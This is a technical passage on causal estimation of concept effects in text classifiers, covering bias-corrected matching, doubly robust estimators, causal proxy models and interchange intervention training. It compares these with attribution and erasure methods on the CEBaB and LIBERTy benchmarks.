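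MCCE with the leftover service held fixed and the standard S-learner both give −2.6 for all of them, an average error of 0.6. In this example, MCCE would therefore beat Gao and Chen's version of the S-learner without removing any confounding. Comparing MCCE with the standard version would show whether the pseudo-concepts add anything.

The pseudo-concepts contain useful information. When Gao and Chen trained MCCE to predict the crowdworkers' star ratings directly, it did about as well as the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, even with two concepts withheld. But accurate prediction does not guarantee correct effect estimates, because the regression in the worked example predicts every score perfectly and still gives the wrong effect for food.

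### Correcting matches with a regression

Matching and regression fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. The match supplies a real output of $f$, and the regression adjusts for the concepts on which the match differs from the original. Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, worked out the properties of this combination. Applied to a concept effect, with $u_x$ and $u_m$ for the other concepts' values in the original and the match, the estimate is

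$$\big[f(m) + g_{c'}(u_x) - g_{c'}(u_m)\big] - f(x)$$

The regression $g_{c'}$ is the one the T-learner uses, fitted to texts in which the target concept has its new value, though the usual implementation fits it only to texts that were used as matches and weights each text by the number of times it was used.

In the earlier example, 20 good-food reviews that praise the service had to be matched with bad-food reviews that complain about it, which raised the average estimate from 2 to 2.2. Among bad-food reviews, good service adds one star. Adding that star to each of the 20 poor matches brings the average back to 2.

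If the match is exact, $g_{c'}(u_x)$ and $g_{c'}(u_m)$ are equal and the correction is zero. A wrong functional form therefore causes error only when the match is inexact, and then only through the difference between the two predictions, whereas in an S-learner it affects every estimate.

Bias correction can make a single estimate worse. The match for the lobster review also praised the quiet, which added 0.23 stars and happened to cancel most of the error from other differences between the texts. Bias correction would subtract the 0.23 stars but leave the error from those other differences.

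For averages over large samples, Abadie and Imbens proved that the correction makes the error shrink at the usual rate, in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, however many continuous variables the matching uses. They also report that corrected matching performed well against both simple matching and regression on simulated data based on a job-training programme. However, they had shown in their 2002 working paper that matching with a fixed number of matches falls short of the theoretical limit on precision even after the bias is gone.

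### Doubly robust estimates

Another combination weights the texts instead of matching them. Let $e_c(u)$ be the probability that a text with values $u$ for the other concepts has value $c$ for the target, which is the propensity score for $c$. The estimated average output if every text had value $c$ is

$$M(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g_c(u_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[C_i = c]}{e_c(u_i)}\,\big(f(x_i) - g_c(u_i)\big)\right]$$

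and the average concept effect is $M(c') - M(c)$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[C_i = c]$ is 1 for texts that have value $c$ and 0 for the others. *The impact of extracurricular education on socioeconomic mobility in Japan* (2025) uses the formula for treatments with several values, which is what three-valued concepts need.

The first term is the regression's prediction for each text. The second measures the regression's error on texts that have value $c$, giving more weight to texts whose combination of values is unusual. The estimate is right in large samples if either the regression or the propensity score is right, so statisticians call it doubly robust.

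Suppose the regression for the 200 reviews mistakenly leaves out service, so it predicts 3.8 for good food and 1.2 for bad food. The propensity scores are correct: 0.8 for good food among reviews that praise the service and 0.2 among the rest. Then

$$M(\text{good}) = 3.8 + \frac{1}{200}\left[80\cdot\frac{0.2}{0.8} - 20\cdot\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right] = 3.5$$

The same calculation gives $M(\text{bad}) = 1.5$, so the effect is 2, whereas the regression alone would give 2.6. If the regression is correct instead, every difference $f(x_i) - g_c(u_i)$ is zero and the propensity scores don't affect the estimate.

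According to *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies* (2026), the estimator has the lowest large-sample variance of any regular estimator when both models are correct. With flexible models, it needs cross-fitting, which means fitting the models on one part of the data and applying them to another.

Double robustness protects against a wrong formula but not against wrong or missing labels, because both models use the same labels. With service labels that are 90% accurate, the estimate is again 2.28. Rare combinations also cause trouble because they get large weights. If only 1% of reviews with certain values praise the noise, each review that praises it gets a weight of 100.

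The full text is a poor substitute for missing labels because it usually states the target concept, so a propensity score that uses all of it is close to 0 or 1. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) addresses this with a method that learns to select only the parts of a text that contain confounding information. Like *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026), it estimates the effects of external treatments on external outcomes and does not explain a classifier.

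Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Toker and colleagues included bias-corrected matching or a doubly robust estimator in their comparisons. The doubly robust estimator gives average effects, so it could be included only in tests of a concept's overall importance. Bias correction works for single texts and would be easy to add to the one-mismatch matching that Toker and colleagues used.

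## Causal proxy models

Wu and colleagues wanted an estimator that takes the text itself as input, unlike a regression on concept labels. They copied the model being explained and trained the copy, which they call a causal proxy model, to predict the original's output for a counterfactual text.

### Training the copy

The copy $q$ has the same architecture as the explained model $f$ and starts from the same weights. Training changes $q$ and leaves $f$ alone. It has two goals:

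- Given a real text, $q$ should return what $f$ returns.
- Given a real text and a requested concept change, $q$ should return what $f$ returns for a text that has the new concept value and is otherwise the same.

The second goal requires training pairs, each consisting of a text $x$ and an approximate counterfactual $\tilde{x}$, which is either a human edit of $x$ or a match. During training, $f$ runs on $\tilde{x}$, and $q$ learns to predict the output of $f$ from only $x$ and the requested change. After training, $q$ needs no counterfactual text.

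In the simpler version of the proxy, a token added to the end of the text specifies the change. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads.) Each combination of a concept and a new value has its own token, so CEBaB needs twelve. The tokens start as random vectors and get their meaning in training. To estimate the effect of the rude waiter, an analyst appends the token for "service becomes positive" to "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". If $q$ then returns 4.6 expected stars, and $f$ gave the original 3.8, the estimate is +0.8.

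With $t_{C \to c'}$ for the token, the two losses and the estimate are

$$\mathcal{L}_{mimic} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, q(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{token} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, q(x;\, t_{C \to c'})\big)$$

$$\text{estimate} = q(x;\, t_{C \to c'}) - f(x)$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{mimic} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{token}$. CE is a softened cross-entropy. Cross-entropy measures how badly one list of probabilities predicts another, and for a given target it is lowest when the two are equal. Softening flattens both lists before they are compared. With the setting Wu and colleagues use, it takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. This gives classes to which $f$ assigns a small probability more influence on training.

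### Interchange intervention training

The other version of the proxy uses a technique that makes a network store a particular piece of information in a particular place. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) introduced the technique to make a network's internal steps follow a simple program.

An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source:

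1. Run the network on the source and record the values of some of its hidden units, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite those units with the recorded values.
3. Read the output.

If the overwritten units encode only service quality, the network outputs its rating of the base review with the service quality of the source review.

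The smallest example that Geiger and colleagues give is a network that computes "$a$ and $b$" for two inputs, each 1 if true and 0 if false. It has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It gets all four inputs right, since the sum is 1.05 when both $a$ and $b$ are true and at most 0.55 otherwise. Suppose we want $h_1$ to stand for $a$ and $h_2$ for $b$. If we take a base input where only $b$ is true and replace its $h_1$ with the $h_1$ from a source input where only $a$ is true, the network should answer "true". But the source's $h_1$ is 0.45 and the base's $h_2$ is 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the network answers "false".

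The normal answers are right only because each unit also picks up 0.05 from the other input. With two units and sixteen ordered pairs of inputs, there are 32 possible swaps, six of which give the wrong answer.

Interchange intervention training adjusts the network's weights so that its output after a swap moves towards the program's answer after the same swap. In the example, one adjustment raises the main weights of the two units to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowers the threshold slightly, after which all 32 swaps give the right answer. The output after a swap depends on the network's runs on both the base and the source, so each adjustment changes how the network processes both inputs.

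Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every base and source, swapping a variable in the program always has the same effect as swapping the matching units in the network. In that case, they call the program a causal abstraction of the network. They also trained networks on an image task, a navigation task and a task about how two sentences relate, and their method gave better results than adding an auxiliary objective or generating extra training data.

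### Swapping a slice of hidden state

Nobody has a program that computes how $f$ rates restaurant reviews. Wu and colleagues therefore use the output of $f$ on the approximate counterfactual as the correct answer after a swap. They reserve a slice of the proxy's hidden state for each concept. To request better service for the lobster review, they choose any training review that praises the service, run $q$ on it, and copy its service slice into the run on the lobster review. With $H_C$ for the slice and $s$ for the source review, the loss and the estimate are

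$$\mathcal{L}_{swap} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, q_{H_C \leftarrow H_C(s)}(x)\big), \qquad \text{estimate} = q_{H_C \leftarrow H_C(s)}(x) - f(x)$$

The source only needs the right value of the target concept, and its comments on food or noise can be negative. The slice is $q$'s only information about the intended change, so training pushes $q$ to store service quality there. Training also pushes $q$ not to store food quality there, because a randomly chosen source would then bring in the wrong value.

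A third loss trains a small classifier to read each concept's label from its slice. The total is $\mathcal{L}_{mimic} + \mathcal{L}_{label} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{swap}$.

BERT's slices are in the tenth of its twelve layers, in the vector for a marker that BERT places before every text. Each of the four slices has 192 numbers, so together they fill the 768-number vector. Wu and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 192 and found that wider slices worked better for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, though each increase helped less. Later layers also tended to work better, but for BERT and RoBERTa the last layer was slightly worse than the one they chose. They compared these options on the test set and used the best one in their main results, which probably overstates the hidden-state version's performance a little.

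### Two sources of training pairs

The human-edited pairs are like those in CEBaB's test set, but they come from the 11,728 texts of the inclusive training set. Using each pair in both directions gives 19,684 in all. In one example from Wu and colleagues, "Great food, poor and very snobbish service" becomes "Great food, very good service".

Exact concept matching on the 1,755 reviews in the exclusive training set produces the 74,574 sampled pairs, about 42 per review. Wu and colleagues also pair some reviews with themselves, so that $q$ learns to keep its output the same when nothing changes.

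Sampled pairs can be very rough matches. The two reviews in one pair are meant to differ only in whether they mention good service, but one says "food was decent but not great" and the other begins "Lovely evening - good service and wonderful food". The labels record that both diners gave an opinion of the food, but not how much they liked it.

Training on sampled pairs also depended partly on human edits. Wu and colleagues ended training when the cosine distance to the reference effects stopped improving on the development set, and those reference effects come from edited reviews. An organisation with no edited texts would need another stopping rule. The choice of rule matters, because the other two distances were still falling when the cosine distance for BERT reached its minimum.

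### Results on CEBaB

The table gives the error distances that Wu and colleagues report for their four five-star classifiers, averaged over three training runs. The "best earlier" column shows the lowest distance any earlier method reached in each row, so no single method achieved all of those scores.

| Classifier | Distance | Best earlier | Token, sampled pairs | Hidden state, sampled pairs | Token, human edits | Hidden state, human edits |
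|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | L2 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| | Cosine | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| | Norm difference | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa | L2 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Cosine | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| | Norm difference | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | L2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| | Cosine | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
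| | Norm difference | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| LSTM | L2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| | Cosine | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| | Norm difference | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Wu and colleagues report that both versions beat the earlier methods by a large margin in every setting. Their table supports this, except that with sampled pairs the hidden-state version for RoBERTa only ties with the best earlier method on the norm difference. With human edits, the margins are large everywhere.

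The hidden-state version did better than the token version in most rows with sampled pairs, but never with human edits. The gaps are small, and the hidden-state scores for GPT-2 with human edits varied by about 0.05 between training runs. The token version is simpler and does about as well, so error distance is not a reason to prefer the hidden-state version.

The proxies learn more than the average effect of each concept change. Wu and colleagues also tested an estimator that averages the effect of a change over all the human-edited pairs and returns that average for every review. For BERT, its L2 distance was 0.80, compared with 0.45 for the proxies trained on the same pairs. Using GPT-3 to rewrite the review, with human edits as examples, gave an L2 distance within 0.03 of the token version's for each classifier.

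### Ablations

To find out which parts of the hidden-state version matter, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are L2 distances with human edits:

| | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Without the label loss | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Without the swap loss | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Swapping slices in an untrained copy of $f$ | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

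The swap loss accounts for nearly all of the gain. Without it, the proxy performs about as badly as an untrained copy, even though the label loss still makes each slice predict its concept. A slice can therefore encode service quality without the network using that slice to compute the rating.

The choice of source review also matters. When the source was a random review with no particular concept value, the L2 distance for BERT with sampled pairs rose from 0.60 to 0.74. When the proxy's own label classifier was used to find a source with the right value, the distance was 0.61. Choosing a source therefore doesn't require human labels once the proxy is trained, although building the sampled pairs does.

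### Why training on matches can beat using one

For BERT, a single exact match had an L2 distance of 0.81, but a proxy trained on thousands of such matches had 0.63 or 0.60. Wu and colleagues attribute their gains to the counterfactual training signal. A more specific explanation, which they did not test, may be that the proxy learns an average over many matches.

Suppose the lobster review has four matches in the training data and $f$ gives them 4.5, 4.9, 4.2 and 4.8 stars. The proxy's input is the same for all four targets, so it does best by predicting close to their mean, 4.6. Its estimate for better service is then +0.8, slightly closer to the reference effect of +1.0 than the single match's +0.7.

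Reviews with the same labels have the same possible matches, so the rest of the lobster review's wording doesn't help predict which match it gets. A token version trained perfectly on sampled pairs would therefore predict one average for each combination of concept values. This would remove the random error of a single match, but any bias that all the matches share would remain. For example, if reviews that praise the service also tend to praise the food more warmly, the proxy learns the effect of the warmer food praise along with that of the better service.

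This explanation makes a prediction that the published numbers can test. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation for top-K matching, averaging can cut the typical error of one match by at most 29%. The table shows how much lower the proxies' L2 distances were than those of a single exact match:

| Classifier | Token, sampled pairs | Hidden state, sampled pairs | Token, human edits | Hidden state, human edits |
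|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 22% | 26% | 44% | 44% |
| RoBERTa | 20% | 19% | 45% | 43% |
| GPT-2 | 24% | 29% | 43% | 43% |
| LSTM | 24% | 26% | 40% | 38% |

No proxy trained on sampled pairs exceeds 29%, while every proxy trained on human edits does. The 29% limit is approximate because an average L2 distance doesn't behave exactly like a standard deviation, but averaging would produce this pattern.

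Gat and colleagues' results for exact matching are consistent with this. For BERT, the L2 distance fell from 0.81 with one match to 0.68 with ten. For RoBERTa it fell from 0.79 to 0.66, which equals the token version's score with sampled pairs. They trained their own classifiers and used a smaller pool of reviews, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, averaging ten matches seems to achieve most of what a proxy gains from sampled pairs, without training a second network.

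Human edits must add information that averaging cannot. An edited review keeps most of the diner's wording, so the original text helps predict how $f$ will rate the edit. If $f$ responds strongly to "excellent lobster" in the original, it will probably do so in the edit too, and the proxy can learn this.

The gap between 0.63 and 0.45 doesn't measure how much bias the sampled pairs leave behind, because it also reflects the shared wording and two other factors. The human-edited pairs come from more than six times as many distinct texts. Crowdworkers also wrote both the training edits and the test edits, so a proxy can score well partly by predicting how crowdworkers edit. A test on average effects would isolate the bias, but Wu and colleagues scored only individual effects.

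The softened loss may add a small bias of its own. Suppose $f$ assigns probability 1 to five stars for 80% of the matches and probability 1 to four stars for the rest. The loss is lowest when the proxy's softened probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Undoing the square root gives ordinary probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06, so estimates that use these overstate the probability of the most common outcome.

### Objections

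Gat and colleagues describe having to train a separate explainer for each explained model as a major disadvantage. A team comparing five classifiers has to train five proxies, and train again whenever it updates a classifier, whereas matching can use the same set of matches for all of them.

Copying also requires the weights of $f$, although Wu and colleagues describe $f$ as a black box. The losses need only the output probabilities of $f$, so someone with query access could instead train a public language model on those outputs. However, the published scores all come from proxies initialized with the weights of $f$.

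A proxy isn't guaranteed to be right about texts unlike its training data. The proof by Geiger and colleagues requires a loss of zero for every possible base and source. With sampled pairs the loss can't reach zero, because the same request has several different targets. A bad match is also easier to detect than a bad prediction, because an analyst can read the matched review and see that it mentions the parking, whereas the proxy returns only probabilities.

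The estimate also reflects the proxy as much as the original model, because only one of the two numbers in the subtraction, $f(x)$, is a real output of the model under audit. In matching, both are, since $f$ is run on two real texts. Suppose $f$ penalizes a phrase that often appears in praise for the service, but the phrase never occurs in the training pairs. The proxy can't reproduce the penalty, and a low loss on those pairs wouldn't reveal the error.

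The hidden-state version was meant to make the proxy itself easier to inspect, but its slices don't separate the concepts cleanly. Wu and colleagues tried to remove the influence of food by replacing the food slice with one from a review that doesn't mention food. The correlation between the food label and the predicted rating fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for the other concepts changed too. In one example review, they also traced which words affected the output through each slice. The noise slice picked out "loud" and the service slice picked out "friendly" and "waiter", but the service slice also picked out "delicious".

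### Replacing the explained model

Wu and colleagues answer several of these objections by proposing to deploy the proxy instead of the original. There would then be only one model, and the explanation would describe the model that makes the decisions. This requires the proxy to do the original task equally well. They compared the two on Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms for each star rating and gives every rating equal weight:

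| Classifier | Original | Token, sampled pairs | Hidden state, sampled pairs | Token, human edits | Hidden state, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

For BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, replacing the original model with its causal proxy would lower Macro-F1 little or not at all. For the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word after another, Macro-F1 fell by up to 0.06. Two classifiers with the same Macro-F1 can still be wrong about different reviews.

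The proxy also has to explain itself. Wu and colleagues recomputed the reference effects from the proxy's own outputs on each pair of test reviews and compared them with the proxy's estimates. The L2 distances were:

| Classifier | Token, sampled pairs | Hidden state, sampled pairs | Token, human edits | Hidden state, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
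| GPT-2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| LSTM | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

They conclude that both versions explain themselves better than they explain the original. This holds for the hidden-state version on L2 distance with either kind of pair, and the distance fell most for the LSTM, from 0.64 to 0.41 with sampled pairs. It doesn't hold for the token version with sampled pairs. All twelve of its distances, over the four classifiers and three measures, are the same to two decimals whether it explains itself or the original. That is unlikely to happen by chance, so one set of numbers may be a copying error.

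A proxy that explains itself is still predicting how its output would change. It rates a review in one run and estimates in another what the rating would be if the service had been good. Only training makes that estimate agree with the rating it would give an actual review with good service. For BERT, the best L2 distance fell from 0.45 to 0.38, which is still far from zero.

Replacing the classifier also helps only an organisation that controls it and hasn't used it yet. An outside auditor can't replace the model under audit. A rejected applicant wants to know what the original classifier did, and she can't learn that from a later replacement with the same accuracy.

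### Large language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend causal proxy models to large language models. Gao and Chen used a causal proxy model as a baseline in 2024, but none of the eight methods that Toker and colleagues compared on LIBERTy is a proxy model. The likely reasons are that companies rarely release the weights of their strongest models, and that fine-tuning a copy of a model with billions of weights takes far more compute than running it on a pool of matches.

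A test on LIBERTy would also require different training pairs. Its reference effects allow mediators to change, so the texts in each pair would have to match only on the confounding concepts. Such pairs are easy to build, but only 500 texts per task would be available for this.

Several other papers build on interchange intervention training, though none of them estimates a concept's effect on an existing classifier. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) used it to give language models a representation of the letters inside their tokens. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for changing a network's hidden states, supports it and shows how to apply it to GPT-2. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to glucose prediction for patients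 with type 1 diabetes, and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes how it could make a medical model ignore variables that should not matter.

Recent work on large language models more often leaves the model unchanged and tries to predict its behaviour. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) searches a model's hidden states for features that carry the variables a task depends on, then uses them to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses an automated system that edits prompts to find out what causes a model's unexpected responses, and judges each explanation by how well it predicts the model's responses to related edited prompts. A causal proxy model makes this kind of prediction, so the same experiments could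 test one without human-written counterfactuals.

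## Why matching often beats attribution methods

Exact concept matching has usually come closer to the reference effects than better-known explanation methods, even though those methods use more information about the classifier. Instead of comparing two texts, as matching does, they look for a concept in a text's representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from the text before it produces an output. This requires access to the classifier's weights, which matching does not need.

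### What the other methods compute

TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") begins with a linear classifier that separates the representations of texts that contain a concept from those of texts that don't. The direction that separates the two groups, $v_C$, stands for the concept. The score for class $k$ is the rate at which the network's output for that class rises as the representation $h(x)$ moves in this direction:

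$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k(C; x) = \nabla f_k(h(x)) \cdot v_C$$

ConceptSHAP divides a prediction among the concepts by means of Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Let $\eta(S)$ be the best reconstruction of the network's output from the directions of the concepts in a set $S$. With $m$ concepts, the score of $C$ is its average contribution to the sets that lack it:

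$$\mathrm{ConceptSHAP}(C; x) = \sum_{S \not\ni C} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{C\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

TCAV and ConceptSHAP are attribution methods. The other three methods erase the concept from the representation:

- INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representation, deletes the direction that this classifier uses, and repeats. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds, although after four or five rounds a new classifier could do no better than chance.
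- LEACE removes everything that a linear classifier could use to predict the concept, in a single calculated step that changes the representation as little as possible.
- CausaLM trains a second copy of the language model on two extra tasks. One pushes the copy to lose the target concept, and the other makes it keep the confounding concept that correlates most strongly with the target.

Each erasure method estimates the effect as the output on the altered representation minus the output on the original. CausaLM computes the output on the altered representation with a new classifier trained on altered representations.

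Neither TCAV nor ConceptSHAP originally estimated effects on single texts. TCAV measured the share of inputs with a positive derivative, and ConceptSHAP divided a network's accuracy among concepts. Abraham and colleagues adapted them by using TCAV's derivative itself, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1, and applying ConceptSHAP to class probabilities instead of accuracy.

### Results on CEBaB

For BERT with five star ratings, the classifier that Abraham and colleagues treat as representative, the error distances were:

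| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Exact matching has by far the lowest norm difference. INLP's small lead on cosine distance is within the variation between training runs, so Abraham and colleagues call the result a tie. The S-learner has the lowest L2 distance.

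The appendix of the same paper adds RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, and it covers versions of the task with two, three and five ratings. Four classifiers, three versions and three distances make 36 comparisons. Exact matching has the lowest distance, or ties for it, in 19 of them:

| Distance | Exact matching lowest or tied | Lowest in the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Norm difference | 11 of 12 | S-learner |
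| L2 | 5 of 12 | Mostly the S-learner |
| Cosine | 3 of 12 | Difference in means, S-learner, INLP |

Matching is therefore better at estimating the size of an effect than at identifying which classes gain and which lose. With only two ratings, the plain difference in means had a lower cosine distance than matching for all four classifiers.

The attribution and erasure methods beat exact matching in only eight of the 36 comparisons, six of them on L2 distance. In five of those six, the winning estimates were probably close to zero, which makes the L2 distance and the norm difference nearly equal. For GPT-2 with five ratings, for example, TCAV has an L2 distance of 0.68 and a norm difference of 0.65. The two can be that close only if the estimates are tiny or point in the right direction, and TCAV's cosine distance of 1.00 shows that they don't point in the right direction.

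The clearest case is CausaLM on the LSTM with three ratings. It had the lowest L2 distance of any method, 0.53 compared with 0.58 for exact matching. But its norm difference was 0.52 and its cosine distance was 1.00, so it apparently estimated almost no effect for any concept.

### Results on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues compared four families of methods on their simulated texts. Their best matcher chose the texts most similar to the original according to a network trained to predict the task's label. They ran LEACE only on disease detection, and only for the three classifiers they had trained themselves. The last two columns below therefore average every method over just those three classifiers on that task:

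| Method | Error distance, all tasks and models | Order-faithfulness, all tasks and models | Error distance, LEACE's cases | Order-faithfulness, LEACE's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matcher | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Exact matching, one mismatch allowed | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| LEACE | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE ranked pairs of effects slightly less accurately than guessing, which would score about 0.5. Its error distance was 0.46 for the T5 classifier, close to exact matching at 0.43, but 0.87 for Qwen.

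Toker and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP only on the ranking of whole concepts by importance, since both it and TCAV mainly describe a model's behaviour over a dataset. These are the shares of concept pairs in the right order, averaged over the same three classifiers:

| Task | Best matcher | Exact matching | Rewriting | LEACE | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | 0.44 |
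| Disease detection | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| CV screening | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.51 | – | 0.46 |

Across the nine combinations of task and classifier, ConceptSHAP put 88 of 210 pairs in the right order, fewer than the 105 expected by chance. For Qwen on the nurse interviews, the three most important concepts were gender, department and age, but ConceptSHAP listed gender, race and seniority. The best matcher also missed department but found gender and age.

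### Taking the direction of the change as input

Matching estimates the effect of a specific change, such as service going from negative to positive. TCAV and ConceptSHAP don't let the user specify the new value. In CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues trained the concept directions to separate reviews that express any opinion of the food from reviews that express none, so praise and complaints were in the same class.

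For a review that doesn't mention the food, TCAV therefore gives the same estimate for adding praise as for adding a complaint. If the two reference effects are exact opposites, their cosine distances from any single estimate add up to 2, so they average 1. TCAV's cosine distances for the four five-rating classifiers were 1.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.02.

Even a crude use of the direction of the concept change helps. The difference in means uses the concept's old and new values and ignores the text, but it had a lower cosine distance than TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM for all four five-rating classifiers. This part of matching's advantage is legitimate, since anyone who asks about a concept change knows which change they mean.

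Exact matching needs a predictor for each of the other concepts, whereas INLP and TCAV need labels only for the target, and only during training. These extra labels account for little of the gap between matching and the other two methods. In the comparison by Gat and colleagues, using one random review with the right value of the target as the match gave a cosine distance of 0.62 for BERT, against 0.58 for exact matching. Their BERT isn't the same trained model as the one in the table above, but 0.62 is still far from TCAV's 1.00.

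### Starting from the classifier's own output

A random match does so well partly because the estimate and the reference effect both subtract $f(x)$. Suppose the classifier is certain that a review deserves one star and would be certain that its counterfactual deserves four. The analyst draws a poor match, which the classifier is certain deserves three stars.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
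|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Estimate | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The match has the wrong rating, but the cosine distance is 0.5, halfway between a perfect score and a random one. The rating of a one-star review can only go up, and any other review provides that information.

This is partly a merit, because the output on the original text is already available and a good estimator should use it. But it also improves matching's score for a reason unrelated to the concept. If $f$ ignored the service, a random match would still usually return a nonzero effect, because the two reviews differ in other ways. Cosine distance can't reveal this fault because it is undefined when the reference effect is zero.

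### Running the original model

Abraham and colleagues suggest that methods may do better on CEBaB when they are closely tied to the model being explained. They note that INLP and matching both use that model directly, whereas CausaLM, which did worse, trains a new one.

Their own results fit this explanation poorly. TCAV and ConceptSHAP use the original model's weights and did worst. The S-learner only fits the model's past outputs and never runs the model on the text it explains, yet it was about as accurate as matching. Exact matching and the S-learner both compare two settings of the concept.

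Both outputs in a matching estimate come from texts people wrote, so the classifier processes the kind of input it has to handle in use. When INLP deletes directions from a representation, the result may not correspond to any text. Gat and colleagues warn that methods that alter hidden states tend to produce implausible ones unless the alteration is carefully controlled.

### Estimating only removal

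INLP, LEACE and CausaLM can estimate the effect of removing a concept, but not the effect of changing it to another value. In CEBaB, two of the six possible changes to a concept are removals.

Erasure can still get the direction right for some of the others. If a review praises the food, removing the praise lowers the rating, and so does replacing it with a complaint. If it complains about the food, removing the complaint or replacing it with praise raises the rating. A review that says nothing about the food has nothing to erase. So the estimate can get the direction right for four of the six changes.

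BERT's predicted rating fell by 1.90 stars on average when food went from positive to negative, but by only 0.82 when it went from positive to unknown. An estimator that uses the positive-to-unknown effect for both changes will often give too small an effect, even if the direction is right. INLP's scores for BERT fit this pattern, with the lowest cosine distance in the table but the second-highest norm difference.

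The published averages combine removals with changes that an erasure method can't represent, so they don't measure how well erasure estimates removal itself. Toker and colleagues partly allowed for this by leaving LEACE out of the nurse and CV tasks, where a concept such as gender can't be absent. But they ran ConceptSHAP on all three tasks, although its concept directions also come from separating texts with a concept from texts without it.

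### Whether ranking removes the problem of units

A matching estimate and the reference effect are both differences between two lists of probabilities. A TCAV score is a rate of change along a direction of arbitrary length, and a ConceptSHAP score is a share of one prediction. If a classifier is additive and its concepts are uncorrelated and equally often good and bad, the Shapley value of a concept differs from the effect of changing it. When good food adds two stars compared with bad food, food gets a Shapley value of +1 in a good-food review, because the value measures the distance from the average review. Changing the food from good to bad has an effect of −2.

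Distances that depend on scale are therefore unfair to attribution methods. ConceptSHAP's L2 distance for BERT was 1.25, worse than the 0.94 of a random guess, and a different scale might have improved it. But cosine distance ignores scale, and both attribution methods still did no better than chance on it.

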